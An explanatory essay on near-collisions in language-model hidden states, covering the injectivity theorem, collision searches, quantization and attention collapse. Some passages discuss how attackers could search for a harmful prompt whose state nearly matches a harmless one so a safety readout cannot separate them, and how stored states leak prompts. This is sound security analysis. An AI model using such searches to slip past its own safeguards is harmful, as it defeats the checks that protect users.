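# Near-collisions in the internal representations of AI models and how they are exploited

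## What is a near-collision, and when is it a weakness?

A neural network turns every input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. A near-collision is a pair of different inputs whose vectors are so close that a later part of the network cannot reliably treat the inputs differently. Many near-collisions are harmless, and some are useful. For example, a model that computes nearly the same vector for a question and its paraphrase will answer both alike. A near-collision is a weakness when the two inputs need different answers. If a harmful request produced nearly the same vector as a harmless one, a safety mechanism acting on that vector would have to block both or allow both, and an attacker could search for such pairs.

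### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers learned during training. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, or dimensions.

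The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each token it can draw on, scores every key against the query, and adds the most information from the tokens whose keys score highest. In the second step, a small network processes each token's vector separately. The resulting vector is the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer.

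After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last-token state alone, as *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) points out. This state is the representation at the final token of the prompt, and earlier tokens affect the prediction only through their influence on it. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes the calculation. The output layer holds one output vector for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the last-token state with each output vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get their inner product, which is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

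A readout is any later component that acts on a representation. Examples include the output layer, a mechanism inside the model that triggers refusals, and a separate classifier that an engineer attaches to the model's hidden states.

### Measuring closeness

Two common measures of closeness between vectors are distance and cosine similarity. Distance is the length of the line from one vector to the other. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The measures can disagree, as with (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are 5 apart but have a cosine similarity of 1.

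A high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model treats two inputs alike. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models of the GPT-2 generation and found that between one and five dimensions dominated the measure in the later layers. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. When they set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed, they found that the predictions were not dominated by the same dimensions as cosine similarity.

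The problem also occurs in later models. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes a memory system whose classifier could not tell "wife" from "brother", and attributes the failure to the two words' hidden states, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The figure for "Paris" and "London" was 0.98. Most of what the relation words' states contained was common to all of them. Three directions accounted for 86% of the variation, and the differences between relations were in the small remainder. The language model could still use those differences, since it continued "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently, so the two states were a near-collision only for the classifier.

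### Closeness is relative to a readout

A collision is a pair of different inputs with exactly the same representation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that such pairs almost surely do not exist in standard language models. A near-collision is a pair of different inputs whose representations are too close for a given component, the readout, to treat differently. Whether a pair counts as a near-collision therefore depends on which readout is specified.

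For the output layer the definition can be made exact. Take two candidate next tokens, *a* and *b*, and measure the model's preference for *a* as the logarithm of *a*'s probability minus the logarithm of *b*'s. Softmax divides every token's term by the same total, so the total cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is an inner product, as the derivation in *MetaSteer* (2026) shows:

preference = (output vector of *a* − output vector of *b*) · last-token state

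The difference between the two output vectors is fixed once training ends. Only the state depends on the prompt. When one prompt replaces another, the preference therefore changes by the inner product of that fixed difference with the difference between the two states. An inner product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives a limit:

change in preference ≤ length of (output vector of *a* − output vector of *b*) × distance between the two states

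Suppose the output vectors differ by a vector of length 2 and the two states are 0.01 apart. The preference can then change by at most 0.02. If the preference for *a* is 0.5 on the first prompt, which makes *a* about 1.65 times as probable as *b*, it must be at least 0.48 on the second. If the correct token after the second prompt is *b*, the output layer cannot make it more probable than *a*.

The same distance would be harmless if the preference on the first prompt were only 0.01, because a change of 0.02 would be enough to reverse it. The threshold between near-collisions and safe pairs therefore isn't a single distance, but depends on the output vectors involved and the strength of the initial preference. For a whole set of prompts, the smallest distance between the representations of any two is called the set's margin. The limit also covers only one choice of token, but a full answer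 is a long series of such choices, each made from a new state.

A model can also treat two states the same when they are far apart. If the output vectors differ by (2, 0), the preference is 0.5 for both (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 100), because the second coordinate doesn't affect it. Yet these states are 100 apart.

Real output layers have directions much like that second coordinate. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) ranks the 768 directions of GPT-2's state by how strongly each one affects the scores through the output layer. The effect drops to almost nothing at around the 755th. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark space", a term from earlier work by Cancedda. States can differ widely in these directions and still receive almost the same scores. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes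 that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) can miss such differences because they measure outputs, even when the differences affect the model's internal computation.

Differences in length can also disappear. Many models rescale the final state to a standard length before the output layer, which turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) shows that the highest-scoring answer then depends only on the state's direction. The distance in the limit above is measured after rescaling.

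Weak directions can still matter, because the effect of a shift in the scores depends on which tokens it affects. If a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", a small shift between those two changes its prediction considerably, while an equal shift between two improbable tokens changes almost nothing. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes this argument.

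### When closeness is wanted

A useful model has to represent some different inputs similarly. For example, it should give the same answer to a question, its paraphrases and its translations. There is some evidence that more capable models do more of this. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of 1,000 English web texts with those of their Chinese, French and German translations. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models they were clearly more alike, so a translation increasingly acts as a duplicate during training. This is only indirect evidence about representations, because the study measured gradients rather than hidden states.

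Studies of the representations themselves give mixed evidence on whether inputs become harder to tell apart as models grow. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so the same sentence can be compared in two forms that share no tokens. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), larger models separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences more sharply, and at 27 billion parameters they did so about equally well in English and both Serbian scripts. Yet the similarity between paraphrases fell slightly as models grew, perhaps because larger models pick up differences in wording that smaller ones miss. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of models that handle subject-verb agreement in different languages. These parts became more similar with model size in some model families, but in others the similarity leveled off or barely changed. More capable models seem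 to represent some inputs more similarly and others less similarly, so greater capability is no reason to expect more or fewer dangerous near-collisions.

### When closeness is a weakness

A near-collision becomes a security weakness when the two inputs need different treatment and someone can find the pair and feed the model the input that exploits it. Two random strings of characters with nearly the same state are not a weakness, because they don't need different treatment. Neither is a pair of vectors that no text can produce, because no one can feed it to the model.

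Researchers can establish a near-collision by measuring the distance between two internal states and specifying a readout. To show that the near-collision *causes* a failure, they need to intervene, for example by moving the states apart and checking that the wrong answer disappears. Showing that an attack *depends* on the near-collision takes still more evidence, because the attack could work through another mechanism even when the states are close.

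### Too sensitive and too invariant

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two opposite errors in image classifiers. A classifier is too sensitive when its answer flips after a change that a human judge considers irrelevant, as in the familiar adversarial example, where imperceptible changes to a photograph produce a wrong label. It is too invariant when its answer stays the same after a change that does matter, and a harmful near-collision is an error of this second kind.

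Their main experiment shows why the readout belongs in the definition. They built a classifier around an invertible network, whose final vector contains everything needed to reconstruct the image. The classification used only as many coordinates of that vector as there were classes, which was 1,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of well-known networks at the time. The researchers combined those 1,000 coordinates from one image with the remaining coordinates from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first, because the readout did not use the rest of the information in the representation. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this to the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding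 enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

Reducing one error can worsen the other. Defenses against adversarial examples commonly train a model to keep its answer under any change below a certain size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and a model that keeps its answer after such a change is wrong. They also tested a defense with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes of a given size. On 50 images that the researchers altered by hand within that size, the model agreed with human judges 12% of the time. The guarantee was valid, but it applied to the original label, and people no longer saw the original digit. On another set of altered digits, an undefended network agreed with people in 80% of cases and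 the defended ones in 27% to 58%.

A better measure of the size of a change is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class nearer than inputs of a different class is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Their experiments, though, test final decisions and don't show what happens inside the network. They cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which differently labeled images with nearly the same scores were harder to find for robust models. A change to the input that leaves the decision the same therefore does not prove that there is a near-collision in the hidden states.

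Language models make both errors. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six mid-2025 models 50 programming problems in which they had swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min", to change the task. They ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant the model had solved the old task. Only 54% of the programs failed these tests, which counted as reacting to the change. Even this figure may be too high, since broken programs also failed. In a separate trial, they deleted 90% of the problem text, and 85% of the programs still passed. The remaining text included a descriptive function name, and when they replaced it with a neutral one, the median pass rate fell to 65%. This suggests that the models recalled well-known problems from a single cue. The researchers did not measure hidden states, so the study shows excessive invariance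 only in behavior. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which adding a little irrelevant context changed the outputs of every model tested.

### Attackers and what they can reach

The most common attack in work on language models is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can typically only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, have the model's parameters but not its training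 data.

How an attacker can exploit a near-collision depends mainly on whether they can read the model's hidden states. An attacker who has the parameters can run the model, compute the distance between two states and search for inputs that reduce it. One who can only query the model has to infer from its answers whether two states are close. Vassilev and colleagues describe a workaround for adversarial examples in general, in which the attacker builds the input on a model whose internals are open and then tries it on the closed one. This can work, but success is only weak evidence that a near-collision in the closed model was the cause. Two models trained separately may not place the same inputs close together, so an input that exploits a near-collision in the first may succeed on the second for some other reason.

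## Do two different prompts ever produce the same internal state?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token state in the kind of model they analyzed. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to states is injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to different outputs. This holds even though several operations inside a language model discard information when taken one at a time. Rescaling removes differences in vector length, and attention computes weighted averages, which can be the same for very different sets of numbers.

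Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. It assumes a fixed vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and initial parameters chosen at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. The model can then be trained for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error. Under these conditions, all possible prompts up to the maximum length have different last-token states with probability one. An earlier result by Sutter and colleagues covered only untrained models, and it concerned the states at all positions together, so two prompts could still have had the same state at the last position.

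### The proof

A toy model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows the main idea. Each parameter is the one-number embedding of a token, and the two tokens collide only if *u* = *v*. On the plane of all possible pairs (*u*, *v*), the pairs that cause a collision form a line. A line has no area, so a point picked at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the proof requires showing that the settings with collisions still take up no volume.

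Nikolaou and colleagues first show that the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near any parameter setting. The model computes its states with additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions by numbers that are never zero and a few other smooth functions, and any combination of these is real-analytic. The squared distance between the states of two given prompts is therefore real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume (a set of measure zero).

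To rule out "zero everywhere", the researchers need only one parameter setting that separates the two prompts, and they construct one for every possible pair. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers. The last-token state is then the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose these vectors so that the two states differ. If the prompts have the same length and last token, they set the attention so that the last token draws almost entirely on the first position where the prompts differ and copies information from it. The number of prompt pairs is enormous but finite, so the parameter settings that make at least one pair collide still form a set with no volume.

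Training has zero probability of moving the parameters into this collision set. For the probability to be positive, a step of gradient descent would have to flatten a region with volume onto a set without any. The Jacobian determinant, the factor by which a step locally stretches or shrinks volume, would then have to be zero throughout a region. But this factor is also a real-analytic function, and the researchers calculated that it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on a set without volume. The same argument applies to every step, including steps that use a single training example or a small batch.

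### Exceptions and assumptions

Collisions are easy to build by setting a model's weights by hand. Replacing a token with another that has exactly the same embedding doesn't change the state. Someone could also give two positions the same vector and adjust the other weights to suppress any remaining information about position. Random initialization and ordinary training produce such exact matches with probability zero, although rarely trained tokens can have nearly identical embeddings.

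Several of the theorem's assumptions match common practice. The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside each layer), and Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 models they surveyed, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to states at every layer and to other smooth training algorithms, such as Adam. The extension does not cover gradient clipping (capping the size of a training step) or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

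Position encoding is a more serious gap. The formal model has a separate learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Many newer models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that when a prompt consists of one repeated token, a model with rotary positions computes the same output at every position, because attention is averaging identical vectors and the weights make no difference. So a token repeated three times and the same token repeated five times have exactly the same last-token state, whatever the model's parameters. Many models avoid this by adding a special start token to every prompt. The number of repetitions then affects how much attention goes to the start token, which changes the state.

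The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of bits. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has states of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number there are at most 2^65,536 different states. Its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives about 2^67,900 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, a length well within the model's limit. Since there are more prompts than states, some prompts must produce exactly the same state, and the model cannot be strictly injective when it runs at 16 bits. We can't tell from this count which prompts collide, and nearly all of these prompts are gibberish.

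### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, which took about 5 billion comparisons per model. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none at any layer. The table gives the smallest distances they measured. The last two models in the table ran with weights rounded to 4 bits.

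| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The last-layer figure for Llama-3.1-8B is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 1.274 in two other places. The 10⁻⁶ threshold is a test for exact collisions, allowing for rounding error. Two states can be much farther apart than that and still be a near-collision for a particular readout.

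In a second test, the researchers looked for collisions where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest internal states, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. This number fits Gemma, whose vocabulary yields about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but not GPT-2, whose smaller vocabulary yields only about 1.3 billion.

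The closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only by one or more line breaks at the end. Such pairs are harmless in most settings, since the two versions rarely need different treatment.

In all six models in the table, the smallest distance grew from the first layer to the last. Nikolaou and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper layers separate prompts more sharply. But von Strauss found that in Llama-3 and Qwen models, the states also get longer with depth. When divided by the average length of the states at each layer, the separation between prompts stayed roughly constant. Much of the growth in distance is therefore probably a change of scale, which matters especially for output layers that act on a rescaled state.

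### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own states, the states identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the model's parameters and the states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. To save time, it uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. Reconstructing a 20-token prompt for GPT-2 takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

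SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. In another test, SipIt recovered 150 sequences of 100 tokens without error, including 50 sequences of random tokens. It still works when the states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

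SipIt depends on states being far enough apart, so it does not exploit near-collisions. It is a privacy risk because anyone who obtains a model's stored states may be able to read the user's text. In principle, the last-token state alone is enough to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to do this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SipIt as working from this state alone.

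Bell also tested whether random noise could protect a single stored state. The attacker knew the statistical pattern of the noise and tried to pick the right prompt from a large set of candidates. Bell tried 1,536 forms of noise, and none provided even moderate privacy while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

### How much error a set of states can tolerate

A set's margin is the distance between its two closest states. No two states can coincide if errors move each one by less than half the margin, a limit von Strauss calls the robust injectivity radius. For example, if the two closest states are 0.620 apart, the radius is 0.310. If each state moves by less than that, even the closest two can't cover the 0.620 between them. An error of exactly 0.310 can move both to the midpoint, where they coincide.

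Quantization is one source of such errors. It stores numbers with fewer bits, for example by rounding each coordinate of a state to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a step. By Pythagoras' theorem, a state with *d* coordinates then moves by at most √*d* × step / 2. This is less than half the margin, and so creates no collisions, if

step < margin / √*d*

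For Llama-3.1-8B, *d* is 4,096 and √*d* is 64. If the margin is the sampled last-layer minimum of 0.620, any step below 0.620 / 64, or about 0.0097, is safe for the sampled prompts.

The number of bits needed for such a step depends on the range of values the model has to store. In von Strauss's scheme, the rounded values are evenly spaced between −*R* and *R*, where *R* is the size of the largest coordinate in any state at that layer, so the step is 2*R*/255 at 8 bits and 2*R*/15 at 4 bits. For a margin of 0.620, the rule guarantees no collisions at 8 bits if *R* is below about 1.24, but at 4 bits only if *R* is below about 0.073. Larger steps don't necessarily cause collisions, because the rule assumes the worst case, in which rounding pushes the two closest states directly toward each other.

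Von Strauss tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No two states were identical at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss considers this consistent with the rule. The comparison is approximate, though, because von Strauss replaced the true margin with a less extreme figure, the 1st percentile of the prompts' distances to their nearest neighbors.

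The experiment rounded the states only after the model had computed them, so it shows collisions but not wrong answers. Rounding a model's weights, a common way to save memory, is a different operation. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances between last-layer states grew by factors of 1.5 to 5.2. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes but does not force its states onto a coarse grid.

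### Longer prompts

The margin does not account for how much two prompts differ. Von Strauss therefore also measured the co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest distance between two states per changed token. For example, if two 512-token prompts differ at 400 positions and their states are 8 apart, that pair's ratio is 8/400, or 0.02. Von Strauss estimated the constant from 50,000 random pairs per layer, using the 1st percentile of the ratios instead of the minimum.

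As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the estimated constant tended to fall, especially in larger models, while the margin relative to the length of the state vectors stayed fairly stable. Some of the decline may occur because the constant is the distance between two states divided by the number of positions where their texts differ. Unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so longer texts give a smaller constant even if the states are just as far apart. The result is therefore only weak evidence that changing a single token has less effect in a longer prompt.

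Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect of length more directly by placing two different prompts before the same human-written text and comparing the states along that text. Some pairs differed in a single word, and others were unrelated. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference between the states shrank roughly as *t*^−0.55 to *t*^−0.7, where *t* is the number of tokens after the prompt, so each tenfold increase in *t* divided it by about 3.5 to 5. States for different continuations still differed from each other by about as much as before, so the prompt's influence became harder to detect.

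Xiang attributes the decline to dilution, since the prompt's share of attention falls as more tokens follow it. Raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens stopped or reversed the decline, which supports this explanation. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 leveled off as prompts grew longer, rather than approaching zero. The two findings are compatible because Xiang's paired prompts differed only in their openings, while Nikolaou and colleagues used prompts that differed throughout.

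### What the theorem leaves open

Two prompts can lead to the same next token even when their internal states are well separated. Nikolaou and colleagues tested prompts designed to produce the same next token. In one test, they added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, so that the next word was always "dog". The smallest distance between last-layer states was 3.494 in Mistral-7B and 6.227 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave models the same translation exercises and sums with different separators, such as a colon or an arrow, between question and answer. Across about 140,000 pairs, the smallest last-layer distance was 2.348.

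*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from states to the model's probabilities for the next token, which almost surely differ between different prompts. But the difference may be only in the tenth decimal place, which would almost never change the token that the model picks. Bell shows that when a state shifts slightly, the change in the model's predictions grows with the square of the shift, at a rate that depends on the shift's direction.

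The theorem also gives no minimum distance, so it would hold even if the two closest states were 10⁻¹² apart. The searches measured distances only for sampled prompts, so the minimum of 0.620 found for Llama-3.1-8B is an upper limit on the minimum across all prompts. GPT-2 has 2.5 billion possible prompts of just two tokens, so 100,000 prompts are a tiny sample, and the more exhaustive test varied only the last token of ten prompts. An attacker would search for a pair that a particular readout confuses rather than pick prompts at random.

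## Why do long repetitive prompts become hard to tell apart?

Attention computes a weighted average over tokens, and an average barely changes when you add one more copy of a value it already contains many times. A model therefore tends to compute nearly the same last-token state for 1,000 copies of a token as for 1,001. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) calls this representational collapse and proves that, under certain conditions, the distance between two such states approaches zero as the prompts grow. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem because the distance can keep shrinking without reaching zero. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "representation collapse", more broadly for different tokens or features becoming indistinguishable in a model's deeper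 layers.

As a toy example, suppose a model represents the digit 1 by the number 1 and the digit 0 by the number 0, and attention weights all tokens equally. For a sequence of one 0 and *n* − 1 ones, the average is 1 − 1/*n*. Adding another 1 at the end raises the average to 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), a change of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The change is about 0.009 for 10 tokens, 0.0001 for 100 and 0.000001 for 1,000.

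### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns a prompt of *n* tokens and the same prompt with one more copy of its last token. It holds if all vectors stay within a fixed size and the influence of position on attention fades to zero as the distance between tokens grows. The last-token states of the two prompts then become arbitrarily close as *n* grows.

The proof starts with the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. If the scores in a prompt of *n* tokens differ by at most δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/*n*, so every weight shrinks toward zero as the prompt grows. A layer adds the weighted average to the last token's existing vector. Both prompts end in the same token, so this vector cancels when one state is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes from the weight on the extra token and from small changes in the weights of the tokens that both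 prompts contain, and both contributions approach zero. The next layer therefore starts from nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies to it.

The limit may matter only for very long prompts. With δ = 5, no weight can exceed about 148/*n*. With δ = 10, the bound is about 22,000/*n*, which has no effect until the prompt is longer than 22,000 tokens. A model that scores one important token far above the rest can keep attending to it through a long prompt, so the theorem does not give a length at which any particular model fails.

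The condition on position also matters. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The attention weights differ by a total of about 0.92 out of a possible 2, however long the sequences are. An extra token changes the distance to every earlier token by one, so a position encoding that produced such a pattern could keep the states apart. The researchers acknowledge that the influence of rotary position embedding does not always fade with distance. In a synthetic test, the states converged under every encoding they tried, but the test used one untrained layer and random vectors, so it is weak evidence about trained models.

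For a run of identical tokens, a later proof does without this condition. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, considered a fixed opening of *k* tokens followed by *n* copies of one token. In the first layer, how attention divides its weight among the identical copies again makes no difference, so only the opening's share matters. The output of attention differs from the output for a single copy, with nothing before it, by at most

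2 · *r* · *k* · e^δ / *n*

where *r* is the length of the longest vector. The result carries over to deeper layers because each layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor. The states for *n* and *n* + 1 copies both approach the state of the single token, so they also approach each other. This holds for rotary embeddings too.

Ordinary text contains many different tokens. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) analyzes a random stream of tokens whose statistics stay the same over time. Under further assumptions about how the vectors are distributed, the last-token state approaches a value that depends only on the current token and the stream's overall statistics, at a rate of 1/*t* after *t* tokens. The result predicts that two long contexts of the same kind become hard to tell apart. It does not predict this for a poem and a computer program, because their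 statistics differ.

### Rounding

In exact arithmetic, a readout could use any difference between two states, however small. But many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so any number within 1/512 of 1 rounds to 1. In the toy example, the average 1 − 1/*n* rounds to exactly 1 once *n* exceeds about 512, which erases the only trace of the zero. In the standard 32-bit format, this happens at about 34 million tokens.

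The threshold depends on how the model stores the information. If it represented the digit 1 by 0 and the digit 0 by 1, the average would be 1/*n*. Since bf16 stores small numbers much more finely than numbers near 1, the digit 0 would remain detectable far beyond 512 tokens. Prompts that differ in length by one token would still become indistinguishable, because 1/*n* and 1/(*n* + 1) begin to round to the same number at about *n* = 180. A real state has thousands of coordinates, so these figures illustrate how rounding turns near-collisions into exact ones but don't predict where a real model fails. Barbero and colleagues point out that quantization to fewer bits should make the problem appear in shorter prompts.

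### Copying and counting errors in 2024

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, Google's 2024 open model. They asked it to count the 1s in a row of 1s, and compared its final states for two rows that differed in length by one digit. When the rows were around 50 digits long, the difference between the states was close to the smallest the number format could register. When the earlier digits were random, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

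When Gemini 1.5, one of Google's leading models at the time, was asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a single 0, it began to answer 1 once the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the 0 came first and the question asked for the first digit, when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be 1, and when ones and zeros alternated. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, even when it worked step by step. By far its most common answer was 100, which suggests it was estimating rather than counting.

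The researchers did not measure Gemini's internal states, so its errors are only indirect evidence of near-collisions. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the copying test, because its prompt ended with instructions rather than a repeated digit.

### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is the loss of sensitivity to particular tokens in the input. Barbero and colleagues measure this sensitivity by how far the last token's final state moves when an input token's embedding changes slightly, and they prove an upper limit on it. Information from a token can take many paths to that final state, because at each layer it can stay at its position or move to a later one. Each path contributes roughly the product of the attention weights along it, and the limit is proportional to the sum of these contributions.

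In a two-layer model reading five tokens, the first token has five paths to the final state and the last token has only one. The imbalance grows with depth, which may be why Gemini found a 0 at the start of a row more easily than a 0 at the end. But a path with small weights carries little information, and models also learn to favor recent tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the extra paths for early tokens and the learned preference for recent ones together explain why models retrieve facts best from the beginning or end of a long text. The derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input and gives only an upper limit on each token's influence.

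Attempts to reconstruct a text from a single last-token state are consistent with this. *Rep2Text* (2025) tested such reconstruction on Wikipedia passages, using states from Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap between the reconstruction and the original, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token passages, though the topic was preserved better than the wording. With a smaller model, the overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens. These scores also depend on the decoder, so some of the missing words may still be recoverable from the state.

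Both over-squashing and representational collapse get worse because softmax gives every token some weight. One remedy is a sliding window, as in Gemma 2, which restricts attention to nearby tokens. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with α-entmax, a function that gives tokens with low scores a weight of exactly zero. They compared the states of two prompts that differed by one extra token. As the prompts grew, the difference between the states quickly shrank toward zero with softmax, but with α-entmax it remained up to 128,000 tokens. They built these inputs to show that sparse attention can prevent collapse, so the test doesn't show how often it would do so in ordinary text. An adaptive version of α-entmax reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of only 64.

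### Counting errors without collapse

A model can also miscount when its states are easy to tell apart. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list that repeated one word ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered correctly.

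Venkatesh then used lists of 3 to 15 words to train linear probes, which predict the count from a weighted sum of a state's coordinates. R² measures their accuracy and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings. In the other two failing models, it was at least 0.95 at the layers where the wrong answer formed.

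Venkatesh applied the output layer to intermediate states to locate the error. In all three failing models, the wrong answer became the leading answer at 85% to 93% of the model's depth, when one layer's MLP block, a small network, added its output. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 before the block acted and 8 afterward, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Venkatesh describes this as the block overwriting a correct count. But 12 was already wrong for a list of ten words, so the output layer could not extract the correct count even before the block acted.

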